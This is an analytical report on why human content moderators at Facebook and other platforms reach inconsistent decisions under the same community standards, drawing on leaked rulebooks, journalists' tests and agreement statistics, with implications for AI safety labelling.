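# Inconsistency among content moderators applying the same community standards, and what it predicts for safety labelling of AI outputs

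## How a written rule becomes a moderator's decision, and what counts as inconsistency

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay up on an online platform. Every large platform publishes rules for its users. Facebook calls its rules the Community Standards, and the lower-case term is used for other platforms' rules too. Moderators, the people who decide whether a post breaks the rules, also receive internal guidance, which is longer, mostly unpublished, and tells them how to apply the community standards. In December 2018, Facebook said it had about 15,000 moderators, working at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages. Although they all apply the same rules, two moderators often reach different decisions on the same post, or on two posts that hardly differ.

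AI companies use a similar arrangement for safety labelling. They pay annotators to mark model outputs as acceptable or not under written guidelines, then use the labels to train and test models and filters. Unlike a moderator's decision, an annotator's label has no direct effect on a live post. Social media platforms have spent some twenty years trying to get large numbers of people to interpret the same rules the same way, so their record may help predict how consistent safety labelling will be.

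### The path of a reported post

Suppose a Facebook user writes a comment containing a racial slur, and another user reports it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first runs automated checks that can close the report without human review. It then ranks the remaining cases by severity of possible harm, speed of sharing and likelihood of a violation. No written document directly governs this stage. Meta trains its software on moderators' past decisions, so the software applies the rule roughly as earlier moderators interpreted it, including their mistakes.

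The comment then reaches at-scale review, the fast first-line work of large and often outsourced teams. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer has a queue of posts, and posts that need context go to people with the right language and subject knowledge. Slurs often need context because the same word can be an attack from one speaker and self-empowerment from another. Accounts differ on how much time moderators have to consider that context. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes outsourced moderators who get through hundreds of items a day, decide each in seconds, and have to memorise complex policies that change often. Facebook said in 2018 that its reviewers had no quotas and that it encouraged them to take the time they needed.

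Moderators work from the Community Standards and internal guidance. In a case about Arabic slurs, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its hardest decisions, names two internal documents: the Internal Implementation Standards and the Known Questions. Meta gave moderators this guidance in English, even for posts in other languages. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, training includes at least 80 hours with a live instructor, followed by practice on a copy of the review system.

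It is unclear how far the internal documents depart from the public ones. Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) told users that the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal guidelines, but the internal Known Questions had their own definitions and examples. In one decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta to narrow the Known Questions' definition of "praise" for dangerous organisations. Even if the public and internal documents are very similar, a line of internal text can still decide a case.

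If the comment comes down, its author can appeal. Facebook had earlier allowed appeals only over whole profiles and pages, but in 2018 it began to extend them to single posts. Search Engine Journal quoted the company's promise at the time that a person would always do the second review, typically within 24 hours. An appeal is a second judgment of whether the post breaks the same Community Standards.

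Escalation, which passes an item to a specialist team with more time, context and discretion, also changes which rules apply. Meta's *Community Standards* separate content that Meta bans outright from content that needs additional context before anyone may act on it, and only specialist teams may apply the rules that depend on context. In its 2022 opinion on cross-check, a programme that gives some posts extra review before Meta removes them, the Oversight Board cites the ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials as one such rule. Specialists may also leave up a post that breaks the letter of a rule if it is newsworthy or does not violate the "spirit of the policy". At the time of the Board's inquiry, cross-check sent only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for enforcement to reviewers with these powers. The specialist team also lacked regional and language expertise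 and relied on colleagues for translations.

The path ends with the policy team, which writes the documents that everyone else applies. In 2018 Facebook held a forum every two weeks to discuss changes to its rules, and published the changes monthly. Meta's *reviewing enforcement incidents* describes weekly meetings on decisions that may have gone wrong. If the Community Standards do not cover a type of harmful content, staff rewrite the policy with outside experts. Sometimes the general rule is sound but the list of slurs lacks an entry, which could have determined the decision on the reported comment. In that case, staff update the internal documentation and train reviewers on it.

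Software now does much more of this work. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) announced that Facebook would use automated systems first for all types of violation, as it already did for spam. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to AI-first enforcement under unchanged Community Standards, in which people still write the policies and make the highest-stakes decisions. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back its outsourced moderation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. Meta says that experts make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that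 users can often appeal only to more AI.

### Why platforms wrote literal rules

The early rulebooks were short. Facebook's moderators once worked from about a page of things to delete. Dave Willner, who later rewrote it, remembered the list as "things like Hitler and naked people". Charlotte Willner, who moderated there before him, recalled being trained mostly to remove whatever made her feel bad. In 2006, YouTube gave its reviewers one page of bullet points.

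Legal theorists would call such instructions standards, and they contrast standards with rules. A standard states a purpose and leaves the person applying it to work out what it requires: don't drive too fast. A rule names something observable: 65 miles an hour. A standard can fit the facts of each case closely, but it costs time and judgment to apply, and two people can apply it in good faith and disagree. Rules are cheap to apply and leave little room for whim. Their fault is that they catch some cases they should not and miss some that they should catch. (The Community Standards, despite their name, have become mostly rules in this sense.)

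Growth pushed the platforms from standards towards rules. YouTube users uploaded 20 hours of video a minute in May 2009 and 48 hours a minute two years later, while the company expanded its review team and outsourced it. Facebook's first moderators were mostly recent American graduates, much like its first users, but the company opened offices in Dublin in 2009 and Hyderabad in 2010, and its users spread across the world. Willner did not think that even forty college students would agree on what counted as racist speech. His first full draft of the new rules, in 2009, ran to roughly 15,000 words, and the internal rulebook later passed eighty pages. The rules were meant to produce the same judgment on a post whoever reviewed it. Willner compared the method to technical writing: moderators can be told to delete photos with orange hats in them, but not photos with ugly clothes.

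Facebook's moderators judged whether a threat was credible by looking for four details (a time, a place, a method and a target), and removed the post if it specified any three. They did not have to judge whether the writer was serious, so the test would catch a joke that mentioned a weapon, a person and a place but miss a serious threat that gave only a name. Bullying was harder to reduce to a rule because it depends on the history between two people, which a moderator cannot see. Jud Hoffman, who ran policy at Facebook, settled on removing a post whenever a private individual reported it as being about them and unwelcome. He was sure that some people gamed this rule, and could not say whether it had been the right choice.

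An episode from the training of reviewers in India, around 2010, supports the literal approach. The trainees had a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual, ending with a catch-all that told them to take down anything that otherwise felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, wrong decisions spiked because members of the team were removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. The observable features had caused no such problem, but the catch-all had let reviewers apply local norms, which shifted the whole group's decisions in the same direction.

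Training can also narrow differences. In experiments by the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, judges largely agreed on legal problems designed to trigger political bias, whereas law students and members of the public tended to decide in line with their politics. This is encouraging evidence that people can be trained to set aside their reactions, but judges train for years, while moderators spend about two weeks in the classroom.

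Meta still attributes inconsistency mainly to the wording of its policies. Its *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says that in theory two reviewers of the same post would always decide alike, but that judgments can vary where policies are "not sufficiently prescriptive". On that view, the way to reduce disagreement is to write more detailed rules. But each new exception is one more thing to remember in the seconds that Blackwell describes, and one more thing that may have changed since the last training session. Whether longer rules add more consistency than they remove is an empirical question, and most of the evidence on moderators bears on it in some way.

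### Four kinds of inconsistency

Complaints about inconsistent moderation run together several problems that have different causes and need different evidence.

The simplest form of inconsistency is when two moderators make different decisions about the same post. Detecting it requires giving the same post to more than one moderator. Facebook did this routinely in the 2010s. It sent some posts to several first-line moderators, and a supervisor decided when their answers differed.

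Users more often notice that a platform treats similar posts differently, such as when it removes one person's joke but leaves up a near-identical one. This is harder to prove, because someone must first decide that the posts are alike in every way that matters under the rule. It can also happen without any two moderators disagreeing, for example when software closes one report and a person reviews the other. Under Meta's cross-check system, as the Oversight Board described it, a post from a listed account could go through up to five reviews, and the process ended as soon as any reviewer found no violation. The same post from an ordinary account could be removed after a single review.

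A moderator may also remove in the afternoon what they left up in the morning. This is a fault if tiredness caused the change, but not if the policy was updated in between. Testing a moderator's consistency therefore requires showing them the same item twice under the same version of the rules, preferably without them recognising it.

Finally, moderators can differ from the policy team. They may agree with one another and still read a rule in a way its writers did not intend, as the trainees did with the kissing pictures. Some of the difference is deliberate. A first-line moderator who removes a newsworthy post and the specialist who restores it have both correctly applied the rules available at their level, so a reversal on escalation is weak evidence on its own that the moderator made a mistake.

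### Agreement, accuracy and kappa

Agreement is how often two people give the same item the same decision, whether or not the decision is right. Accuracy is how often decisions match the answer an auditor or policy team treats as correct. Small differences in accuracy matter because platforms make so many decisions. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At that rate, even 99% accuracy would leave about a million mistakes a day.

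Moderators can agree with each other and still be wrong, because many of them can make the same mistake, called a shared error. For example, one Meta reviewer after another left up a cartoon of Serbs as rats that the company later accepted was hate speech. When two moderators give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Any error above that minimum comes from cases where both are wrong, which can't be detected by comparing their answers.

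Accuracy has its own weakness, because someone has to supply the correct answer. Facebook once removed a famous war photograph from a post by a user named Egeland. Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet* argues that a paid reviewer almost certainly made the decision and that it was not a mistake, though much of the press called it thoughtless or even automatic. Facebook had a policy on that specific image, and Reuters reported that trainers had used the photograph as an example of a post to remove. The reviewer was accurate by the internal guidance, and the critics were objecting to the guidance itself.

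Raw agreement has one more defect: some of it comes from chance. Two people who each leave up nearly everything will agree nearly all the time without reading a word. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each removed posts at their own overall rate but chose the posts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

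If two moderators are each right 90% of the time, both on posts that break the rules and on posts that don't, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of posts. Both are right on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If half the posts break the rules, each moderator removes half of all posts. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. If only one post in ten breaks the rules, each moderator removes 90% of the posts that break them and, by mistake, 10% of the rest, for a total of 18% of all posts. The moderators still agree on 82% of posts, but chance agreement rises to 0.18 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.705, and kappa falls to about 0.39.

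| Out of 1,000 posts | Half break the rules | One in ten breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both moderators remove | 410 | 90 |
| Both leave up | 410 | 730 |
| They differ | 180 | 180 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | about 70.5% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | about 0.39 |
| One moderator's removals that are correct | 90% | 50% |

The moderators are equally skilled in both columns. Kappa and precision, the share of removals that are correct, differ only because the mix of posts does. In the right-hand column, each moderator removes 180 posts, 90 of which broke no rule. That column more closely resembles a queue of raw user reports. In the mid-2010s, Facebook users flagged more than a million items a day, and the vast majority broke no rule. A platform that ranks its queue by likelihood of violation moves towards the left-hand column. A kappa from one queue is therefore a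 poor guide to another unless the share of violating posts in each is known.

The example also shows why a second opinion is attractive. If the platform in the right-hand column removed a post only when both moderators said so, it would take down 90 posts and be right about 81 of them. Precision would rise from 50% to 90%, but nine more violating posts would stay up. This gain depends entirely on the assumption that the moderators' errors are independent. If both moderators had instead learned from the same misleading training example and made mistakes on exactly the same posts, they would agree every time and kappa would be 1, but half of their removals would still be mistakes.

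## Outside tests: reporting posts and comparing the answers

Anyone with an account can report a post, note the platform's response, and compare it with the response to another report. Journalists and campaign groups have tested platforms this way for at least a decade. The method needs no cooperation from the company and tests the whole review process on real posts. But testers see only the report and the response, so they usually cannot tell whether an odd result came from a moderator, from software or from the rule itself.

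### Reporting the same post again

In 2016, reporters at the American broadcaster NPR flagged nearly 200 Facebook posts that might count as hate speech against black or white people in the United States. According to NPR's *From Hate Speech To Fake News*, Facebook later changed its position on dozens of them, removing some and restoring others. It did so in some cases after NPR flagged the post a second time through the ordinary system, and in others after NPR took the post to Facebook's headquarters.

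A change after a second flag is good evidence of inconsistency, because the post and the reporting route stayed the same. A change after a call to headquarters is weaker evidence, because the call was an escalation and the people there knew that a news organisation was watching. NPR gives a single total for both kinds of change, so the number that followed a second flag is unknown.

NPR's sources blamed speed and missing context. Former Facebook employees said that moderators decided on a flagged item every ten seconds on average, which NPR calculated to be 2,880 items in an eight-hour shift. Facebook said the numbers were wrong but did not offer others. One source said that most items were easy, but that easy and hard ones arrived in the same pile, so moderators began working automatically and did not notice when an item needed judgment. Without context, a comment such as "Becky looks pregnant"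 could be bullying or a compliment, and the moderator more or less guessed.

In one of NPR's cases, a user commented on a video of a police officer kicking someone, calling for people to organise and start "sniping" the police. The comment came from a city in Minnesota, days after an officer had shot Philando Castile dead a few miles away. Moderators left it up, and headquarters later called that a mistake. A source thought the moderator probably could not see the full post, the user's profile or the video. If so, the moderator and headquarters may have read the rule the same way and differed only in what they could see.

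ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, from December 2017, describes a private group called Double Standards, whose members repeatedly flagged the same posts about women. Users could not yet appeal decisions on individual posts, so they hoped that one of their reports would eventually reach a sympathetic moderator.

Reporting the same post repeatedly makes sense only if moderators differ. Suppose each moderator who sees a certain rule-breaking post has a 60% chance of removing it, and they decide independently. One report then brings the post down 60% of the time, and four reports bring it down about 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). Repeated reports can also bring down harmless posts. If each moderator has a 10% chance of wrongly removing one, seven reviews will bring it down about 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). Facebook told ProPublica that it used software to recognise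 duplicate reports and capped the number of times it would review one post. Those measures limit mass reporting, but they also make it harder for an outsider to measure disagreement by reporting the same post many times.

Publicity or a personal contact often worked better than another report. Of the hundreds of readers who sent posts to ProPublica, only the musician Janis Ian said that Facebook had reversed a decision in response to feedback. Her fans had protested and contacted people they knew in Silicon Valley. The digital rights group EFF (2025) surveyed users about the removal of abortion-related posts and found that in many cases people needed a direct connection to Meta to get an account back. In *Online Antisemitism*, the Anti-Defamation League tested five platforms after the October 2023 attack on Israel and found that most acted only when it escalated its reports through direct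 channels. The British fact-checkers Full Fact complained in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) that TikTok had rejected their appeal over a video. After they published, TikTok restored the video and called the removal an error.

These reversals are not neutral second opinions, because the company knows who is asking. It may reverse a borderline decision to end bad publicity, or defend a poor one to avoid admitting a pattern. An independent reviewer avoids that problem. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears challenges to platforms' decisions under EU law, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026 and often overruled the platforms. But its cases come from users who already think the platform got it wrong.

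### Why 22 mistakes in 49 is not an error rate

ProPublica gathered its posts through an open call. ProPublica's *Have You Experienced Hate Speech on Facebook?* invited readers to describe their experiences to an automated Messenger account or in a survey. It followed the newsroom's publication of Facebook training documents in June 2017. Readers sent in more than 900 posts, and ProPublica asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 of them, all from people who believed that moderators had erred. ProPublica also published the answers item by item, which makes it possible to sort them by Facebook's original decision:

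| Facebook's answer | Had left the item up | Had taken it down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted a mistake | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Defended the decision | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Item broke the rules, but no moderator had judged it | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Not enough information | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All items | 38 | 11 | 49 |

The six unjudged items include private messages whose recipients had blocked the sender without reporting the message. They are failures of the reporting system and provide no evidence about moderators.

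Facebook's own count differs from the item-by-item list, on which 29 items broke the rules and 18 did not. In *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, Justin Osofsky, Facebook's vice president for global operations, wrote that 28 of the items broke the Community Standards and 19 complied with them. The 28 appears to be the 22 mistakes plus the six unjudged items, but that sum is not a count of violations, because four of the mistakes were posts that Facebook should not have removed. Osofsky also defended the decision to "keep up" all 19 of the others, although Facebook had taken five of them down.

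The share of mistakes in the sample, 22 of 49 or 45%, doesn't show how often moderators got hate speech decisions wrong, because wrong decisions were likelier than right ones to reach ProPublica and nobody knows by how much. If a wrong decision was about 15 times as likely to be included, an overall error rate of 5% would produce a sample with about 45% mistakes. If it was a little over three times as likely, an error rate of 20% would produce the same share. The sample is also a poor guide to whether moderators more often leave up too much or remove too much, since readers were mostly complaining about hate speech that had stayed up.

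The 49 answers still help distinguish enforcement errors from objections to the rules. Facebook conceded 22 errors under its own rules. The 19 decisions it defended suggest that many other complaints were about the rules themselves. For instance, Facebook permitted attacks on a religion but not on its members, and it withheld its usual hate speech protections from public figures.

Measuring an actual removal rate takes far more work. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew representative samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all 375 million posted publicly on one day in September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet under Twitter's own definition of hate speech. Five months after the tweets appeared, 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. Only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain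 about three, which helps explain why groups with small budgets pick their posts by hand. Even this removal rate doesn't measure moderator error, because outsiders don't know whether a moderator ever saw the tweets that stayed up, and users may have deleted some of the missing ones themselves.

Testers make mistakes too. In a European Union exercise in November and December 2025, monitoring bodies from 24 countries sent platforms 3,356 notices of alleged illegal hate speech. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) puts the share removed at 60.6%. But according to Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code*, a significant share of the reported cases were disputed or erroneous, partly because the monitoring bodies had misused the reporting channels. NPR had a related problem when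 it asked two newsroom veterans to judge posts without Facebook's internal guidance. They guessed that Facebook would allow two posts containing racial slurs, but it removed both. They also wanted to take down a picture of a noose with a racist sign, but Facebook kept it because the picture showed no victim.

### What matched posts establish

A matched pair avoids some of these problems, because the tester compares two decisions and does not need a representative sample. ProPublica's clearest pair concerned threats against Muslims. A reader, Holly West, reported a graphic picture with a caption saying the only good Muslim was a dead one. Facebook told her the picture broke none of its Community Standards. But Facebook removed a one-line comment reading "Death to the Muslims" after users reported it repeatedly. When ProPublica asked about the picture, Facebook removed it too, and both posts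 turned out to violate the same hate speech policy.

The pair shows that Facebook's review process gave opposite answers to two posts that broke the same rule, so one of the answers was wrong. It does not show that two moderators would have disagreed about either post. One was an image and the other was plain text, and the comment had drawn more reports and perhaps more reviews. A single moderator could have made both decisions. One pair, picked because it is striking, also does not show how often this happens.

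These tests also depend on who decides that two posts match. ProPublica displayed three further pairs on shared themes as examples of inconsistency. In one of them, Facebook had originally left up both posts. It distinguished between them only after ProPublica inquired, on the ground that one attacked a religion and the other attacked its members. The moderators had therefore treated the posts consistently but made a mistake on one. The Double Standards group similarly reported two pictures of women in shopping carts that it considered the same kind of content. Facebook kept one and removed the other, possibly because the second woman was bloodied and a separate rule banned mocking the victims of serious injuries.

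Newer tests have used identical or near-identical material, which avoids disputes over whether the posts were similar enough to compare. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) identified more than 3,000 pornographic adverts that Meta had approved over the previous year. When the investigators posted identical content from ordinary accounts, Meta removed it. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X and reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

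Both tests isolate the effect of the route that content takes through the company. The result on X is too lopsided to come from random variation among moderators, and Li attributes it to the legal pressure behind copyright claims. Since May 2026, a US law has also required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). Neither test repeated the same post on the same route, so neither measured disagreement between moderators.

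### Who, or what, rejected the report

The most detailed recent test, Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), followed each post from publication to appeal. The group monitored Facebook from August 2025 to July 2026 and collected 232 posts that it judged serious enough for international human rights law to allow or require restricting them. It found the posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals from other organisations, so they are not a representative sample. More than half targeted the Rohingya, the mostly Muslim minority that Myanmar's military attacked in 2017.

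The group first waited a month without reporting anything, and 132 of the 232 posts disappeared. Facebook may have removed them, on its own or after other users reported them, or the people who posted them may have deleted them. The group then reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to it. Facebook removed three, rejected 89 reports and never answered eight. The group appealed all 89 rejections, and 13 more posts came down, which left 84 online.

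The 3% success rate for reports needs careful interpretation because the posts had already been on Facebook for a month, so the easiest cases had probably been removed. Human Rights Myanmar also set aside the most dangerous posts and reported them immediately. It judged the posts by a United Nations test that weighs context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likely harm, assuming that anything serious enough to meet the test would generally also break Facebook's rules.

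The median response time was four days for a report and six and a half for an appeal. Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most appeals exactly 156 hours after. Successful reports and appeals showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have rejected some cases automatically when they reached a deadline, but says it cannot rule out other explanations, such as batch processing.

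A machine probably issued most of the rejections, since people working through a queue would finish at scattered times. A timer on each report explains the identical waits better than a batch job run at a set hour, which would produce them only if the reports had also gone in at a set hour. A person or a model might still have looked at the post earlier and left the timer to send the answer. The successful cases look more like real assessments, but either a person or a model could have made them, since both now review content for Meta. In the 13 successful appeals, a person or a model may have been examining the post for the first time, so these appeals are weak evidence that two moderators disagreed.

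Other tests from 2026 suggest that many reports get little or no review. Jewish Insider (2026) describes an ADL test in which researchers reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts in January and February. Instagram removed 19, and in 20 cases it said it lacked the capacity to review the report. The World Jewish Congress checked 754 antisemitic posts on several platforms in May, and The Jerusalem Post reports that 613 were still online. The Algemeiner's *Social Media Fails to Curb Rising Antisemitism* (2026) gives removal rates of 19.5% for posts users had reported and 18.2% for unreported posts. Reporting seems to have made little difference, although this was not a controlled experiment because users chose which posts to report.

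The older tests are therefore better evidence than the new ones on the narrower question of whether moderators apply a shared rule the same way. In 2017, Osofsky wrote that Facebook could not rely on AI for hate speech as it did for nudity, and depended on its reviewers to assess what users reported. When Facebook changed its decision after a second report in those years, a person had probably made at least one of the two decisions.

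## Leaked guidance and moderators' accounts of using it

Outside testers compare decisions without seeing the instructions behind them. Leaked documents contain some of those instructions, and moderators have told reporters what happened when they tried to follow them. This evidence can show whether a pair of odd-looking decisions came from a mistake or from the rule itself. Journalists tend to publish the strangest rules and can interview only moderators who are willing to talk, so the evidence can't show how often moderators disagree.

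### What the leaks contained

Most of the leaks concern Facebook, although others have covered TikTok and, more recently, companies' rules for chatbots. In May 2017, The Guardian's *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence* drew on more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. Many of the rules gave moderators an observable test to use in place of judgment. Anyone with more than 100,000 followers counted as a public figure and had less protection than private individuals. Moderators could allow sexual activity in handmade art but not in digital art. They had to delete "Someone shoot Trump" because it targeted a head of state, but could leave up advice on how to snap a woman's neck because Facebook did not consider it a credible threat.

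A month later, ProPublica published training slides on hate speech, which it had redrawn. Facebook said the wording might have changed slightly in newer versions.

The largest leak became public in December 2018, when The New York Times published *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, based on more than 1,400 pages provided by a Facebook employee. Facebook confirmed that the documents were authentic but said it had since updated some of them. They were dozens of presentations and spreadsheets with no master file, and the hate speech guidelines alone were 200 pages long. By contrast, the guidelines Facebook had published that April were nearly 8,000 words long, according to *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post*. The leaked files included country briefings and a list of banned groups, so the difference in length doesn't measure how many rules were secret. Facebook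 said the files were only for training, but moderators said they consulted them every day.

In March 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by "Ugly" People and the Poor* published two TikTok moderation documents. One listed 64 offences in livestreams, each with a penalty. Some were easy to apply consistently, such as a one-day ban for deliberately giving the finger more than twice. It was harder to be consistent about "disrupting national unity", which brought a permanent suspension but which the document did not define. The second document told moderators to keep videos out of TikTok's main feed if the person in them had "too many wrinkles". Two moderators could follow that instruction faithfully and still exclude different videos.

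TikTok said that most of the livestream rules were no longer in use or never had been, and that it had already dropped the rules on appearance. The Intercept's sources said both sets were in force until at least late 2019. A leaked document can show that someone wrote a rule, but readers often can't tell whether moderators were using it on the day of a disputed decision.

### How "white men" came to be protected and "black children" did not

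One of the slides ProPublica published contained a quiz question whose correct answer was that Facebook protected white men from hate speech, but not female drivers or black children.

Techdirt's *Facebook 'Hate Speech' Rules Protect Races And Sexes* describes the formula on the slides, which defined hate speech as a protected category plus an attack. The protected categories were sex, race, religious affiliation, ethnicity, national origin, sexual orientation, gender identity, and serious disability or disease. Unprotected traits included age, occupation, appearance, social class and political ideology. Attacks included calls for violence, slurs, curses and degrading generalisations.

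Many posts attack people who share two traits. If Facebook protected both traits, it protected the group. If it protected only one, the group was a "subset", and users could attack it much more freely. The Week's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech* adds a pair of Irish examples:

| Target | First trait | Second trait | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race: protected | Sex: protected | Protected |
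| Black children | Race: protected | Age: not protected | Not protected |
| Irish women | National origin: protected | Sex: protected | Protected |
| Irish teens | National origin: protected | Age: not protected | Not protected |
| Female drivers | Sex: protected | Being a driver: not protected | Not protected |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religious affiliation: protected | Being radicalised: not protected | Not protected |

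A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that Facebook left subsets unprotected because groups such as female drivers did not seem especially sensitive, and because its default was to allow speech. The same rule also left Black children unprotected.

This logic explains two decisions that would otherwise look inconsistent. After a terrorist attack in London in 2017, the US congressman Clay Higgins wrote a Facebook post calling for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and the post stayed up. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people were racist. Facebook removed the post and disabled Delgado's account for a week. Both decisions were correct under the rule because Higgins had attacked a subset of Muslims, while Delgado had attacked a whole race. Two well-trained moderators would have agreed on both posts, so critics who found the outcome perverse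 were objecting to the policy itself.

Techdirt defended the rule, arguing that letting thousands of moderators follow their own sense of what was hateful would be worse. Facebook had some evidence for this view. Dave Willner, who wrote its early rulebook, told Vice's *The Impossible Job* that the company had tested telling moderators to use their judgment. When it compared pairs of moderators who didn't know each other's answers, they often disagreed. Willner did not say how often, or how much agreement improved under the detailed rules.

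The detailed rules also give moderators more chances to make mistakes. A moderator has to work out whom a post targets, split the target into traits, remember which traits Facebook protects, decide whether the words amount to an attack, and check for exceptions. If a moderator gets each step right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all five will be right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The final decision will be right somewhat more often than that, because some mistakes don't change the outcome.

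Even people who know the rule well can disagree about whom a post targets. In December 2015, Donald Trump posted a call for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. The documents indicate that this broke the rule against calls to exclude a protected group, but a person close to Facebook's decision-making told ProPublica that the target could be Muslim immigrants, a subset with less protection. Mark Zuckerberg decided to leave the post up as part of the political debate. Techdirt, which had the slides, reached the right result on the Higgins decision but gave the wrong reason. It said that Facebook did not protect religions, which was true, but Facebook did protect the followers of a religion, and Higgins was calling for people to be killed.

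Exceptions add further steps to a moderator's decision. After large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe, Facebook made migrants a "quasi-protected" group. Moderators had to remove calls for violence against migrants and dehumanising generalisations about them, but not calls to exclude them or generalisations that were merely degrading. A user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". The decision could depend on whether a word was an adjective or a noun, and machine translation may not preserve that difference.

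By January 2025, Meta no longer treated a comparison to filth as hate speech, according to training material in The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025). But the distinctions in the new examples were just as fine. Moderators were to allow a post that said migrants were no better than vomit, but remove one that said Muslims made the writer want to throw up, because it claimed a group caused sickness. The material also allowed "Japanese are all Yakuza" but not "Black people are all drug dealers", even though it said Meta now permitted all generalisations about behaviour. A moderator could memorise those two examples but would struggle to apply them to a third group.

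Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, told Vice that the company had to weigh each new exception against the risk of "lower accuracy and more errors". Facebook has since changed some of the results in the table. By August 2018 it protected women drivers, and Meta's *Hateful conduct* now counts age as a protected trait when a post combines it with another, so it covers black children. These changes make the rule easier to defend, but a moderator who still goes by the 2017 version will get those posts wrong.

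### Updates, late exceptions and local rules

Moderators had to remember many policy changes. Vice reported that Facebook revised its hate speech slides more than 20 times in five months, sometimes several times within a few days. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* examined 18 policy updates from 2018 and 2019. Updates were usually presentations of 10 to 20 slides. The first six slides of one from December 2018 covered the vomit emoji, dead suicide bombers, cannibalism, the solicitation of children and dangerous viral challenges.

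Between these official updates, managers posted guidance almost daily on Workplace, Facebook's internal social network. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes the result at a Phoenix, Arizona, site run by the outsourcing company Cognizant. Workplace ranked posts by engagement, so old instructions could appear above new ones. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up, and moderators followed whichever post they saw. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

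Newton interviewed a dozen people from this one site, so their experience may not be typical. After learning of the interviews, Facebook offered Newton a visit to the site, where a spokeswoman said that the moderators' stories did not match most contractors' daily experience. Five volunteers told Newton that they felt safe and supported, but their boss was sitting beside them. One also said that tricky decisions regularly stumped him.

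When the actor Burt Reynolds died in September 2018, fans posted a famous nude photograph of him from a 1972 magazine. His arm covered his crotch, but the picture showed pubic hair, and Facebook did not count body parts as cover for genitals, only objects. Moderators removed it. By the next day, Facebook had told the press that automatic nudity detection had removed the photograph by mistake and that the company would restore the posts. BuzzFeed News found that the outsourced moderators did not hear about the exception until four days later. In the meantime, moderators who followed their instructions would have agreed with one another but contradicted the company's public position.

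Vague terms caused disagreement among moderators. Facebook had a rule about mocking a "premature death" but had not defined the term when Senator John McCain died of a brain tumour at 81. Moderators debated whether someone who had outlived the average American man could die prematurely. A few months later, Facebook defined a premature death as one with an external cause, such as an accident or murder.

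When the rapper XXXTentacion was shot dead, Cognizant's team leaders told moderators to mark posts mocking his death as cruel. Facebook later reversed that instruction on the grounds that he was a violent criminal. However, the written exemption covered people convicted of violent crimes, and he had died awaiting trial. The reversal therefore left moderators without a clear rule for later cases.

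Contractors sometimes filled such gaps themselves. Three former moderators told Newton that a Cognizant team leader had made up a rule that pictures of erotic choking could stay up unless the fingers depressed the skin. Moderators in Phoenix told BuzzFeed News that one middle manager did most of the interpreting for the site. They sent questions to Facebook through a shared spreadsheet, and many went unanswered. Moderators at one site could therefore become very consistent with one another while drifting away from every other site. They may not have known this, since most could not tell whether a clarification came from Facebook or from Cognizant.

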